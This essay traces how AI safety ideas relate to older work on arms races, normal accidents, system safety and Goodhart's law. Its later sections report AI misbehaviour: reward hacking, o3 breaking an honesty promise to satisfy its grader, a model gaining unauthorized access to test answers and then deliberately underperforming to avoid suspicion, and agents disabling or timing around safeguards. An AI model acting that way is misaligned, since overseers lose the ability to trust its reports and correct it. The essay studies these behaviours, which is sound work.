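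The thread drew thirteen top-level answers, including the argument over disaster preparedness, but they can't be used to estimate how often the community reinvents ideas. People proposed concepts because they already suspected a match, and nobody counted the ones they passed over. Nobody named an academic equivalent for some entries, such as "scout mindset", but this may only mean that nobody looked. Users also weren't sure what a vote of disagreement with an answer meant. Finding a match doesn't establish whether credit was given, because a concept can have an academic equivalent and cite it. A better test would draw concepts at random from the forum's glossary, ask outsiders to search for earlier versions, and then check whether the original posts cite them.

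### Models of AI races

Researchers who analyse AI races formally are usually much more careful about sources. An early model, "Racing to the precipice" by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, circulated in 2013, a year before Alexander's essay, and appeared in a journal in 2016. In the model, each team has some level of skill and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The more safety the winner gave up, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger. Surprisingly, so can information, because teams that know they are nearly level have more reason to give up safety. When the essay came out, Armstrong called the Moloch idea very interesting and said that his institute might study it under a more respectable name.

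*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) openly borrows its definition of a collective action problem from the social theorist Jon Elster, who had derived it from the economist Thomas Schelling. Elster required that each party do better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do", which covers only the prisoner's dilemma. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield acknowledge changing this phrase to "given what we expect others will do", which also covers the assurance game, in which a laboratory rushes because it expects its rival to.

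Askell and colleagues then list five conditions that help companies cooperate. One is trust, and the other four concern payoffs: companies gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, gain little from cheating, and lose little if someone else cheats. They also warn that hostile talk about AI development can be self-fulfilling. Drawing on the economics of product safety, they suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom in the same way because regulation and liability have made unsafe products expensive to sell.

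Other work on AI starts from the older theory. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarizes a primer by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum that introduces the social science of collective action and then applies it to AI. The primer sorts proposed solutions into government regulation, private markets and community self-organization, the last of which Ostrom studied. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in strategic situations, treats races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. It cites Schelling and the political scientist Robert Axelrod, among others.

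Even so, calling a race for capability a prisoner's dilemma is an assumption. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 points each in a round, while two safe players earn 1 each. Game theorists call this a Deadlock, and if nothing else mattered, the players would be right to race. The dilemma comes from the risk that builds up over the whole game. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the chance that a player loses everything. Mutual safety is therefore better only if *p* is above about 13%, and below that the players have no collective action problem.

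In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the amount of danger also determines the outcome. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed speed. Once the leading system gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Earlier models of research races did not include this shared danger. Drew Fudenberg co-wrote one of the 1980s papers on research races that the new paper cites, so the older literature and the work on AI share an author. Fudenberg and Koh also thank Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the standard account of structural risk, in their acknowledgements.

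Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and "pacing", in which the firms hold back to let safety catch up, is the only one when the risk is high. In between, either can happen. The two laboratories follow the same pattern, since if each one that rushes brings a more than two-in-three chance of disaster, both do best to be careful whatever the other does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also measures the separate pressures that make companies race. It calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and claims as new only the separation of these pressures and the measurement of their sizes.

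On secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and his co-authors. In their model, a firm that can hide its best systems until release has more reason to break a tacit truce, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Transparency therefore helps preserve the truce. The two results are compatible because the teams in "Racing to the precipice" decide only once. They can use information to judge how much safety they must give up to win, but not to respond to what a rival does. Openness about capabilities is thus safer when companies can still change course after seeing each other's results.

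## Normal accidents and the engineering of safe systems

In models of AI races, a disaster is a chance event that haste makes more likely. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how disasters unfold and concluded that some systems would eventually have one even if nobody hurried and everybody did their job. He called these disasters normal accidents, which may be rare but follow from the system's design.

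### What happened at Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Perrow reconstructed the accident in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), three years before his book *Normal Accidents* appeared. The trouble probably began when a faulty valve let water into the equipment that purified the plant's water supply. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, to lower the pressure in the reactor, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

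The control panel indicated that the relief valve was closed. The plant had added this indicator after an earlier failure of the valve, but it only showed whether the valve had received a signal to close. The operators also saw contradictory readings, with pressure falling in the reactor core but rising in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the pressure steady. No instrument directly measured how much water covered the core. The operators worried that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can cause serious damage, so they cut back the emergency pumps, as they had been trained to do. This starved the core of water.

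More than half of the core melted. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counted four failures, one of them in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of them on its own.

The same kind of valve had stuck in 1977 at a plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the pumps. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo warning about it, but departments were still passing the memo around when Three Mile Island melted down. The company then sent new instructions to every plant with this equipment. Several months later those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the revised version was close to the original.

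### Complexity, coupling and safeguards

Perrow sorted systems by two properties. In a system with *complex interactions*, a failure in one part can affect another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see or understand. This happens when parts share equipment, sit close together or feed back into each other. A chemical plant, for instance, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. In a linear system such as an assembly line, by contrast, everyone can see which steps a breakdown will hold up.

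*Coupling* describes how much slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and there are few substitutes for a missing part or person. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, improvise or change the order of the steps.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Assembly line | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear plant |

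A university has many surprising interactions, but somebody can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. When a dam breaks, there is little time to act, but the cause is usually plain. Operators of a nuclear plant may face both problems, with only minutes to respond to something they have never seen before. This combination also makes it hard to decide who should be in charge, because tight coupling requires quick decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, while complex interactions require decisions by people close enough to the equipment to work out what is wrong.

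Designers can't test for every combination because there are too many. Perrow reports that the plant had one or two thousand valves. Two thousand valves would form almost 2 million pairs and about 1.3 billion groups of three. Most of these valves never affect each other, but engineers would have to know which ones do. Adding one safety valve would create another 2,000 pairs.

Safeguards can therefore cause accidents as well as prevent them. They can also encourage people to take more risk. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup for the rubber ring that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Managers went ahead with a cold-weather launch in 1986 partly because they trusted the backup, but when the first ring failed, it caused the second to fail too.

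Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign systems that have both properties and could kill hundreds of people at once. But he didn't think his theory explained most disasters. He attributed the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Chernobyl explosion and the gas leak at Bhopal in India to large, avoidable mistakes.

### The dispute with high-reliability theory

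Some organizations run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied air traffic control and US aircraft carriers to find out how. They credited constant training, duplicate checks, a habit of looking for trouble and a willingness to let people at the bottom act. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Their work became known as high-reliability theory, which holds that good organizations can prevent the accidents Perrow thought inevitable.

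The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses from the US nuclear weapons system, and sided with Perrow. Although the system had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, which seems to support high-reliability theory, Sagan found many close calls, and organizations that often failed to learn from them because they put their own interests ahead of safety.

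Near misses can't really settle the matter, though. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) remarks that Sagan's cases could show either how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a pioneer of system safety, wrote the paper with Dulac and other colleagues, and it criticises both theories.

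They object that Perrow's categories don't predict accident rates. He rated aircraft as complex and tightly coupled and mining as less complex, but airliners rarely crash and mining has always been dangerous. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some ratings from how often a system had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Coupling also depends on design. Air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately loosened its coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping planes far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

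Perrow used the same example in his encyclopedia article, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. He agreed that designers can loosen a system, but stressed that this reduces efficiency and that owners have reasons to refuse. Leveson and her co-authors accept the tradeoff but think engineers can often find a good compromise.

They object that high-reliability theory's model organizations are special cases. In these organizations, the technology changes slowly, the staff understand almost all of it, and safety is either the purpose of the work or easy to put first. An aircraft carrier in peacetime, for example, can cancel flights in bad weather. Few companies are in that position, and an AI company that releases a new system every few months without fully understanding how it works is especially far from it.

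### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's most influential objection is that both theories confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it meets its specification. Safety means freedom from unacceptable losses, and it depends on how the parts work together.

Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which was normal. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Every part had worked correctly, so more reliable legs or software would not have helped. The designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

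Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers first identify the states that a system must never enter and turn these into constraints, such as "the power must be off whenever the access door is open". They then ask who or what enforces each constraint. Usually it is a hierarchy, in which operators control equipment, managers oversee operators and regulators oversee the company. Each level limits what the level below can do and needs feedback on whether the limits are working. An accident means that control failed somewhere, perhaps years earlier.

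Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists four things a controller needs, whether human or machine: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act on the system, a way to observe its state, and an accurate model of how it works. At Three Mile Island, the operators wanted to protect the reactor and had working pumps, but they couldn't observe the position of the relief valve, so their model of what was happening was wrong. Perrow would say that the plant was too complex to understand in time, whereas Leveson would look for the missing feedback. Her diagnosis is more useful to someone running the plant, but Perrow could answer that engineers only learned from the accident which indicator was missing.

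The method can produce surprising results before an accident happens. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, from Congress down to the engineers. In the model, attempts to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because hurried work had to be redone, and made the design much less safe. If AI development works the same way, some of the racing in the previous section's models would gain very little time. But software companies can test and release a product far more quickly than NASA can build a spacecraft, so the figure may not apply to AI.

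### The word and the discipline

Dobbe's 2022 chapter applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI and complains, in effect, that people who build and regulate AI have yet to absorb them, though aviation did so long ago. It criticizes research called "AI Safety" for concentrating on the internals of the model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a later reply to the International AI Safety Report, argues more bluntly that AI safety has confused safety with the reliability of models. A face recognition system can work perfectly and still harm people if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Conversely, pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because they can fall back on training and live measurements.

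The strongest evidence in that reply is the International AI Safety Report's glossary, which defines a system as models plus components such as interfaces and filters, and leaves out the people who use them. A reader who relied on this definition would tend to overlook remedies such as training, work rules or a ban on certain uses. Dobbe acknowledges, however, that the report also recommends system safety and defines it to include organizations and human factors. The complaint is that the executive summary omits this advice.

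An earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024, in circulation since 2020), tested the vocabulary of AI safety against real accidents. It took three problems from a well-known 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues and matched each to a case. For "safe exploration", the problem of a system doing harm while it learns, it used fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars. Uber's managers could check afterwards whether test drivers had been paying attention, but rarely did. The official investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. In the Tesla crash, the driver could have overridden the autopilot but relied on it too much to do so in time.

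Their example of "scalable oversight", the problem of judging a system's work when good feedback is scarce or expensive, was an IBM tool for recommending cancer treatments. A Texas hospital had spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept the tool from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug changed how doctors treated some lung cancers, the tool did not change its recommendations because the drug's approval rested on only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer.

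These cases show that a technical label can miss the main cause of an accident, but not how often this happens, because Raji and Dobbe hand-picked them. They also don't cover the cases that worry many safety researchers most, in which a capable system works against the people in charge of it.

Raji and Dobbe ask for a "socio-technical framing" but do not accuse anyone of failing to cite Perrow or Leveson, and they cite neither themselves. Instead, they cite accident investigations and a classic article on how people misuse automation. Dobbe then built the 2022 chapter around Leveson's work, so her absence from the first paper's references was evidently a poor guide to how useful Dobbe would find her ideas.

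Part of the quarrel comes from a change in the meaning of "safety" that Fearnley and Habli describe. In safety science, a safe system usually poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, to property or to the environment, and "health" has mostly meant injury, death and severe psychological damage. In AI, "safety" now also covers biased decisions, threats to democracy, emotional distress from chatbots and existential risk. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change partly to the technology, since AI, unlike a valve, can discriminate against job applicants or make users emotionally dependent.

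Existential risk is an odd item on that list, because killing everyone would harm human health. Fearnley and Habli count it as a new kind of harm partly because it also includes a permanent loss of human control over the future. The critics have also widened the word well beyond its traditional definition. Dobbe's reply to the International AI Safety Report discusses fossil fuels, inequality and attacks on democracy.

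Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the wider meaning of "safety" is progress. It may lead developers to look for harms they would have missed and require them to state which harms they claim to have prevented. But it also causes disputes about what the field is for. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

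### Who credits Perrow and Leveson

Writers on AI risk have drawn on this literature for years. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018), a conference paper on how to govern AI that companies deploy quickly or under competitive pressure, takes the term in its title from Perrow. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which Maas co-wrote and published the same year, applied disaster research to existential risk.

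A more prominent example is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety. It devotes a chapter to accidents that arise from how organizations work. The chapter names Perrow and his book, retells part of the Three Mile Island story, and takes advice from research on high-reliability organizations. The idea of normal accidents has therefore reached mainstream AI safety research.

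Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's literature review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), cites Raji and Dobbe, as well as a paper by Leveson's group on the limits of Perrow's theory. The critics cite Leveson more heavily. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists at least nine works she wrote or co-wrote.

The older theory's influence on what safety researchers recommend is harder to show. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside advise organizations to use several layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. Suppose each of three monitors overlooks 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook only 0.1%. But if the monitors are copies of one model, they may all overlook the same 10%, and then the second and third add almost nothing. *Challenger*'s backup ring had the same problem. Perrow's work gives anyone who follows the advice a reason to check whether the layers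 can fail together, though it doesn't show that the advice is wrong.

### The flash crash

The best-documented normal accident among interacting computer programs occurred in automated trading. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official report that September.

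Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future value of the S&P 500 share index. The company set the program to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of the same size within the previous twelve months had taken more than five hours because the company had also taken price and time into account.

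High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts at first, then tried to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The report compares this to a game of hot potato. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell more. At 9% of volume, the program tries to sell 4,500 contracts in a minute when 50,000 change hands, and 9,000 if the same contracts change hands twice as fast, even though no new buyer has arrived.

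By about 2:45, E-Mini prices had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, and the value of standing offers to buy had dropped to less than 1% of its morning level. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

In the market for individual shares, safeguards made things worse. Many firms had set their systems to pause trading when prices moved too far, so that people could check for errors. Each pause was sensible on its own, but so many firms paused at once that most of the buyers disappeared. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, went through at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier, including some at a cent a share and others at $100,000.

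This fits Perrow's theory closely. The trading was fast and full of feedback loops, and the selling program used volume as a sign of willing buyers, much as the operators at Three Mile Island took a signal sent to the valve as a sign of the valve's position. The five-second pause helped because it briefly loosened the coupling. In Leveson's terms, the program also lacked an obvious constraint, such as a rule to stop selling if the price fell too far.

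The crash may not have been purely a normal accident. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with trying to move prices by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders mattered is still disputed. If they mattered a lot, the crash was partly misuse, though one trader's fake orders could have led to a collapse only in a fragile market.

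### Many agents, and agents with goals

Companies now give AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, access to the same accounts, code and markets. Perrow's theory suggests three problems to look for. Agents can act faster than people can follow, which removes slack. They often rely on reports from other agents instead of checking for themselves. If many agents run on the same model, one unusual input may mislead them all at once.

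Leveson and colleagues describe a further problem that arises when several controllers share responsibility. Each may assume that another has taken a necessary step, or they may take steps that conflict. For example, one agent might order supplies for a hospital while another cancels suspicious payments. If a price rise makes a payment unusually large, the second agent blocks it. The first agent sees that no delivery is coming and orders again, which looks even more suspicious. The hospital runs out of medicine even though both agents follow their instructions. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this problem.

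The remedies from air traffic control and the stock market also make sense for AI agents. A company can limit how much an agent may spend in an hour, keep groups of agents apart, or have a person confirm an order before an agent repeats it. These measures slow things down, so competition discourages companies from using them. Perrow would expect companies to accept tight coupling for efficiency.

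The theory helps less if an agent has a goal that conflicts with its safeguards. The failures Perrow describes are accidental, so they rarely coincide. He noted that US plants had 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. None became another Bhopal, because other conditions were missing, such as the wrong wind or a crowd nearby. Suppose an AI system can do serious harm only when three independent safeguards are down, and each is down 1% of the time. The chance that all three are down at a random moment is one in a million. That figure means little if the agent can tell when the safeguards are down and wait for that moment, and still less if it can disable them.

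Both theories take some account of goals. Sagan showed that people inside an organization may put their own unit's interests ahead of safety, and Leveson's hierarchy can restrict a component whatever it is trying to achieve. But the hierarchy depends on accurate feedback from its lower levels. Engineers can replace an indicator that gives false readings and expect the new one to work. An agent that wants to avoid correction, however, may learn what the new indicator measures and change its behaviour to produce acceptable readings.

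## Goodhart's law in bureaucracies and in machine learning

Employers and governments struggled with people gaming indicators long before anyone trained an AI system. AI researchers call the problem Goodhart's law, meaning that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people or machines are rewarded for scoring well on it. The law is named after an economist, so it would be hard to accuse safety researchers of presenting it as their own discovery. They could still have overlooked much of what other fields learned about it, including how to deal with it.

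### The law before AI

In 1938, Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon reviewed ways of measuring police, libraries and other city services. *Holding accountability to account* reports that they found numbers mostly unsuitable, because most services have several purposes and somebody has to judge how much each one matters.

V. F. Ridgway's "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements" (1956) collected cases in which measuring work made it worse. Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, summarizes several of them. A public employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they hurried and placed few applicants in jobs. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked easy ones as the month ended and left more urgent ones waiting. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway's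 best-known point is that employees tend to treat a measure as defining what matters in their job, even if managers only wanted information. Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”* suggests that this popular business slogan probably goes back to Ridgway, who was warning against careless measurement.

Two better-known versions date from 1975. The management scholar Steven Kerr's "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" gave the example of universities, which hope for good teaching but mostly reward research. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, was writing about monetary policy. Central banks had found stable relationships in past data, such as the one between the amount of money in circulation and interest rates, and hoped to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart warned that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed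 upon it for control purposes".

In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more officials rely on a number to make social policy decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on audits of British universities, which refers to earlier work by Keith Hoskin.

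### Hospital targets in England

From 2001, England's Department of Health published annual star ratings for public hospitals, ambulance services and other health organizations. Each rating combined about 50 measures, including a small set of key targets. Managers who did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What’s Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror". (They also trace Goodhart's law to the failure of British money-supply targets in the 1980s, which is too late. They cite a 1984 reprint.)

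Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by spring 2004 only 5.3% did. Some ambulance services had reached 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but by 2003 the worst service reached nearly 70%. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The share who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

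Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed help for other people. Hospitals also had to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

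The worst harm occurred at a hospital that met its target honestly. The target required it to see new eye patients quickly, so it cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and probably more.

Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Patients' reports suggest that some of it was. In 2004/05, hospitals claimed to have seen 96% of emergency patients within four hours. Only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly, but this was up from 69% two years earlier. An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that targets and terror had reduced English waiting times. "Collapse" is therefore too strong a word here. The targets shortened waits, though some of the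 reductions harmed patients in ways the ratings did not record.

### The mathematics of a proxy

Part of Goodhart's law needs no cheating. Suppose an employer gives job applicants a test. Let *G* be an applicant's true ability, *N* the luck of the day and *M* the score, so that

M = G + N.

Assume that *G* and *N* are independent, follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and average zero. An applicant who scores *m* then has an expected true ability of

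E(G | M = m) = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)),

where the variance, Var, measures how widely a quantity varies. If ability and luck vary equally, the fraction is one half. An employer who chooses an applicant for a score of 3 should expect a true ability of 1.5, because the other 1.5 is, on average, luck. If luck had three times the variance of ability, the expected ability would be only 0.75.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the 1880s. It disappoints employers but does not mislead them much, because a higher score still predicts higher ability.

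The danger grows if errors are occasionally enormous. Imagine a thousand applicants whose ability and luck each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose a computer fault adds 100 points to one random applicant's score. That applicant comes top, with an expected ability of 0. The employer would have done better to choose somebody who scored 3. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a stronger result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the error follows a power law (a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common) and extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value. With normally distributed errors, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. The harm a proxy does therefore depends heavily on its rarest errors, which are also the hardest to find by testing.

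### Strong rewards and unmeasured work

The eye clinic needs a different explanation, because its measure was accurate and the harm came from neglecting work that nobody measured. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed such cases in 1991, in a classic paper on principal–agent theory, the economics of getting someone who knows more than you to act in your interest. They showed that a strong reward for one task draws effort away from others.

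Take a teacher with 10 hours a week to divide between exam practice and teaching pupils to think for themselves. The school can measure only exam results. Without a bonus, the teacher would spend 3 hours on exam practice. Suppose that spending *t* hours instead is as unpleasant as losing (*t* − 3)² dollars, and that the school pays a bonus worth *b* dollars for each hour of practice. The teacher chooses *t* to maximize

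bt − (t − 3)²,

which gives t = 3 + b/2. Pupils need both kinds of teaching, so let their benefit be the product of the two numbers of hours.

| Bonus per hour | Exam practice | Independent thinking | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3 hours | 7 hours | 21 |
| $4 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 25 |
| $8 | 7 hours | 3 hours | 21 |
| $14 | 10 hours | 0 hours | 0 |

A small bonus for exam results helps pupils, but doubling it cancels the gain, and a $14 bonus leaves them with nothing but exam practice. Exam results improve with each increase, so a school that looked only at those results would keep raising the bonus.

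Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should sometimes pay a fixed salary or tie pay only weakly to performance, even on work that can be measured. The employer can also divide jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest. Bevan and Hood infer from this model that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion if important work remains unmeasured.

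### What safety writers credit

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses Goodhart's law as one source of "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. In its example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot notices that the office is cleaner when the robot uses more bleach, and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain.

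"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) credits the law to economics and cites Goodhart. But the definition it puts in quotation marks is a close variant of Strathern's sentence, and its roughly 170 references do not include Strathern, Campbell, Ridgway, Kerr or Holmström. It also says there is less earlier work on wrong objectives than on some of its other problems. That may have been true of machine learning, but Ridgway's paper was already 60 years old.

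*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. The job test is a case of *regressional* Goodhart, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates with a basketball team that chooses players by height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy works in the ordinary range but fails beyond it, like a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm. In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the relationship changes it. Someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills may build so many that the windmills alter the wind. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with different goals. The usual example, which may be a legend, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

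Separating the four categories is a real contribution because they need different remedies. More accurate measurement helps with the job test but doesn't stop the cobra breeders. The paper has only seven references, yet it treats the law's history better than *Concrete Problems* does. It cites Campbell as well as Goodhart, says that Campbell arguably came first, and notes that its four categories don't match what either originally discussed. It leaves out Ridgway, Kerr and Holmström. It also doesn't cite Galton for regression, though few statisticians would.

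*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) extended the idea to a whole society. In the first half of this forum post, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. Police forces, for instance, might reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer without making them safer. The post has no reference list, and nobody in its longest early comment exchange, which is about whether the story ends with robot armies, asks where the mechanism came from.

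The exchange shows how Christiano's worry goes beyond the hospital case. English officials could ask patients how long they had waited. Christiano imagines AI systems trained to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video. He expects the videos to look fine even after things have gone badly wrong, because the facts that would reveal the problem would be too complicated for humans to understand. Carl Shulman doubted that this situation would last, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and people without it would soon lose control entirely. Christiano agreed that the period might seem brief to an onlooker.

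### Producing the effect on purpose

A government cannot run the same hospital twice, once with a target and once without, and it cannot directly observe the true quality of care. Machine-learning researchers can come much closer to doing both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models to imitate its scores. They optimized a language model's answers for the proxy score while tracking the gold score, which rose at first but fell with enough optimization.

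In the simplest version, the language model wrote many answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. The change in the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where *d* measures how far this selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gold score peaks when *d* is 5 and returns to its starting level when *d* is 10. No study of hospitals could yield such a curve. Gao and his co-authors interpreted their results using Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants but did not expect to see the adversarial one, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the formula might fail once models could.

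By 2026, researchers were studying models that do take account of whatever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model does what its developers want or what it expects its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward. The two usually coincide, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

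The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made two copies of the same model and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The team used documents because a capable model might disbelieve a simple statement of the grader's preference in the test, or recognize the test. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The team ran this experiment on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from earlier and later in the same training run, and measured how often each broke the promise.

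| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents, so most of the difference comes from how much more honest it became when it expected honesty to be rewarded. This is encouraging if its grader rewards honesty, but worrying if the grader can be satisfied by dishonesty.

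The team's coding tests count against the explanation that later versions simply absorb documents better. The tests used harmless matters of style, such as which kind of loop to write, where the grader preferred one option and users or developers preferred another. Averaged over 14 tests, o3 followed the grader's preference more as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

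The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

These o3 versions came from a run without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the product OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. But Højmark and colleagues could test for gaming in a way that Bevan and Hood could not, by changing what a model expected of its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changed too. Bevan and Hood divided health workers into "saints", "honest triers", "reactive gamers" and "rational maniacs", but could not say how many there were of each, because a manager who meets a target honestly and one who games it may report the same number.

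Some models also hide how well they can perform. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorized access to the correct answers in one test, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Soviet factory directors had a similar habit. The economist Alec Nove observed in 1958 that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%, since planners based each year's target on the previous year's output.

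### The remedies safety writers did not read about

Safety writers readily name Goodhart, so missing credit is a weak complaint about Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) even cites a paper on machine learning that Goodhart co-wrote. A fairer complaint is that *Concrete Problems* and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* cite almost none of the research on how organizations limit the damage from Goodhart's law. Other papers partly fill this gap. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses how to design better measures, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recommends outside audits and combining several metrics with qualitative accounts.

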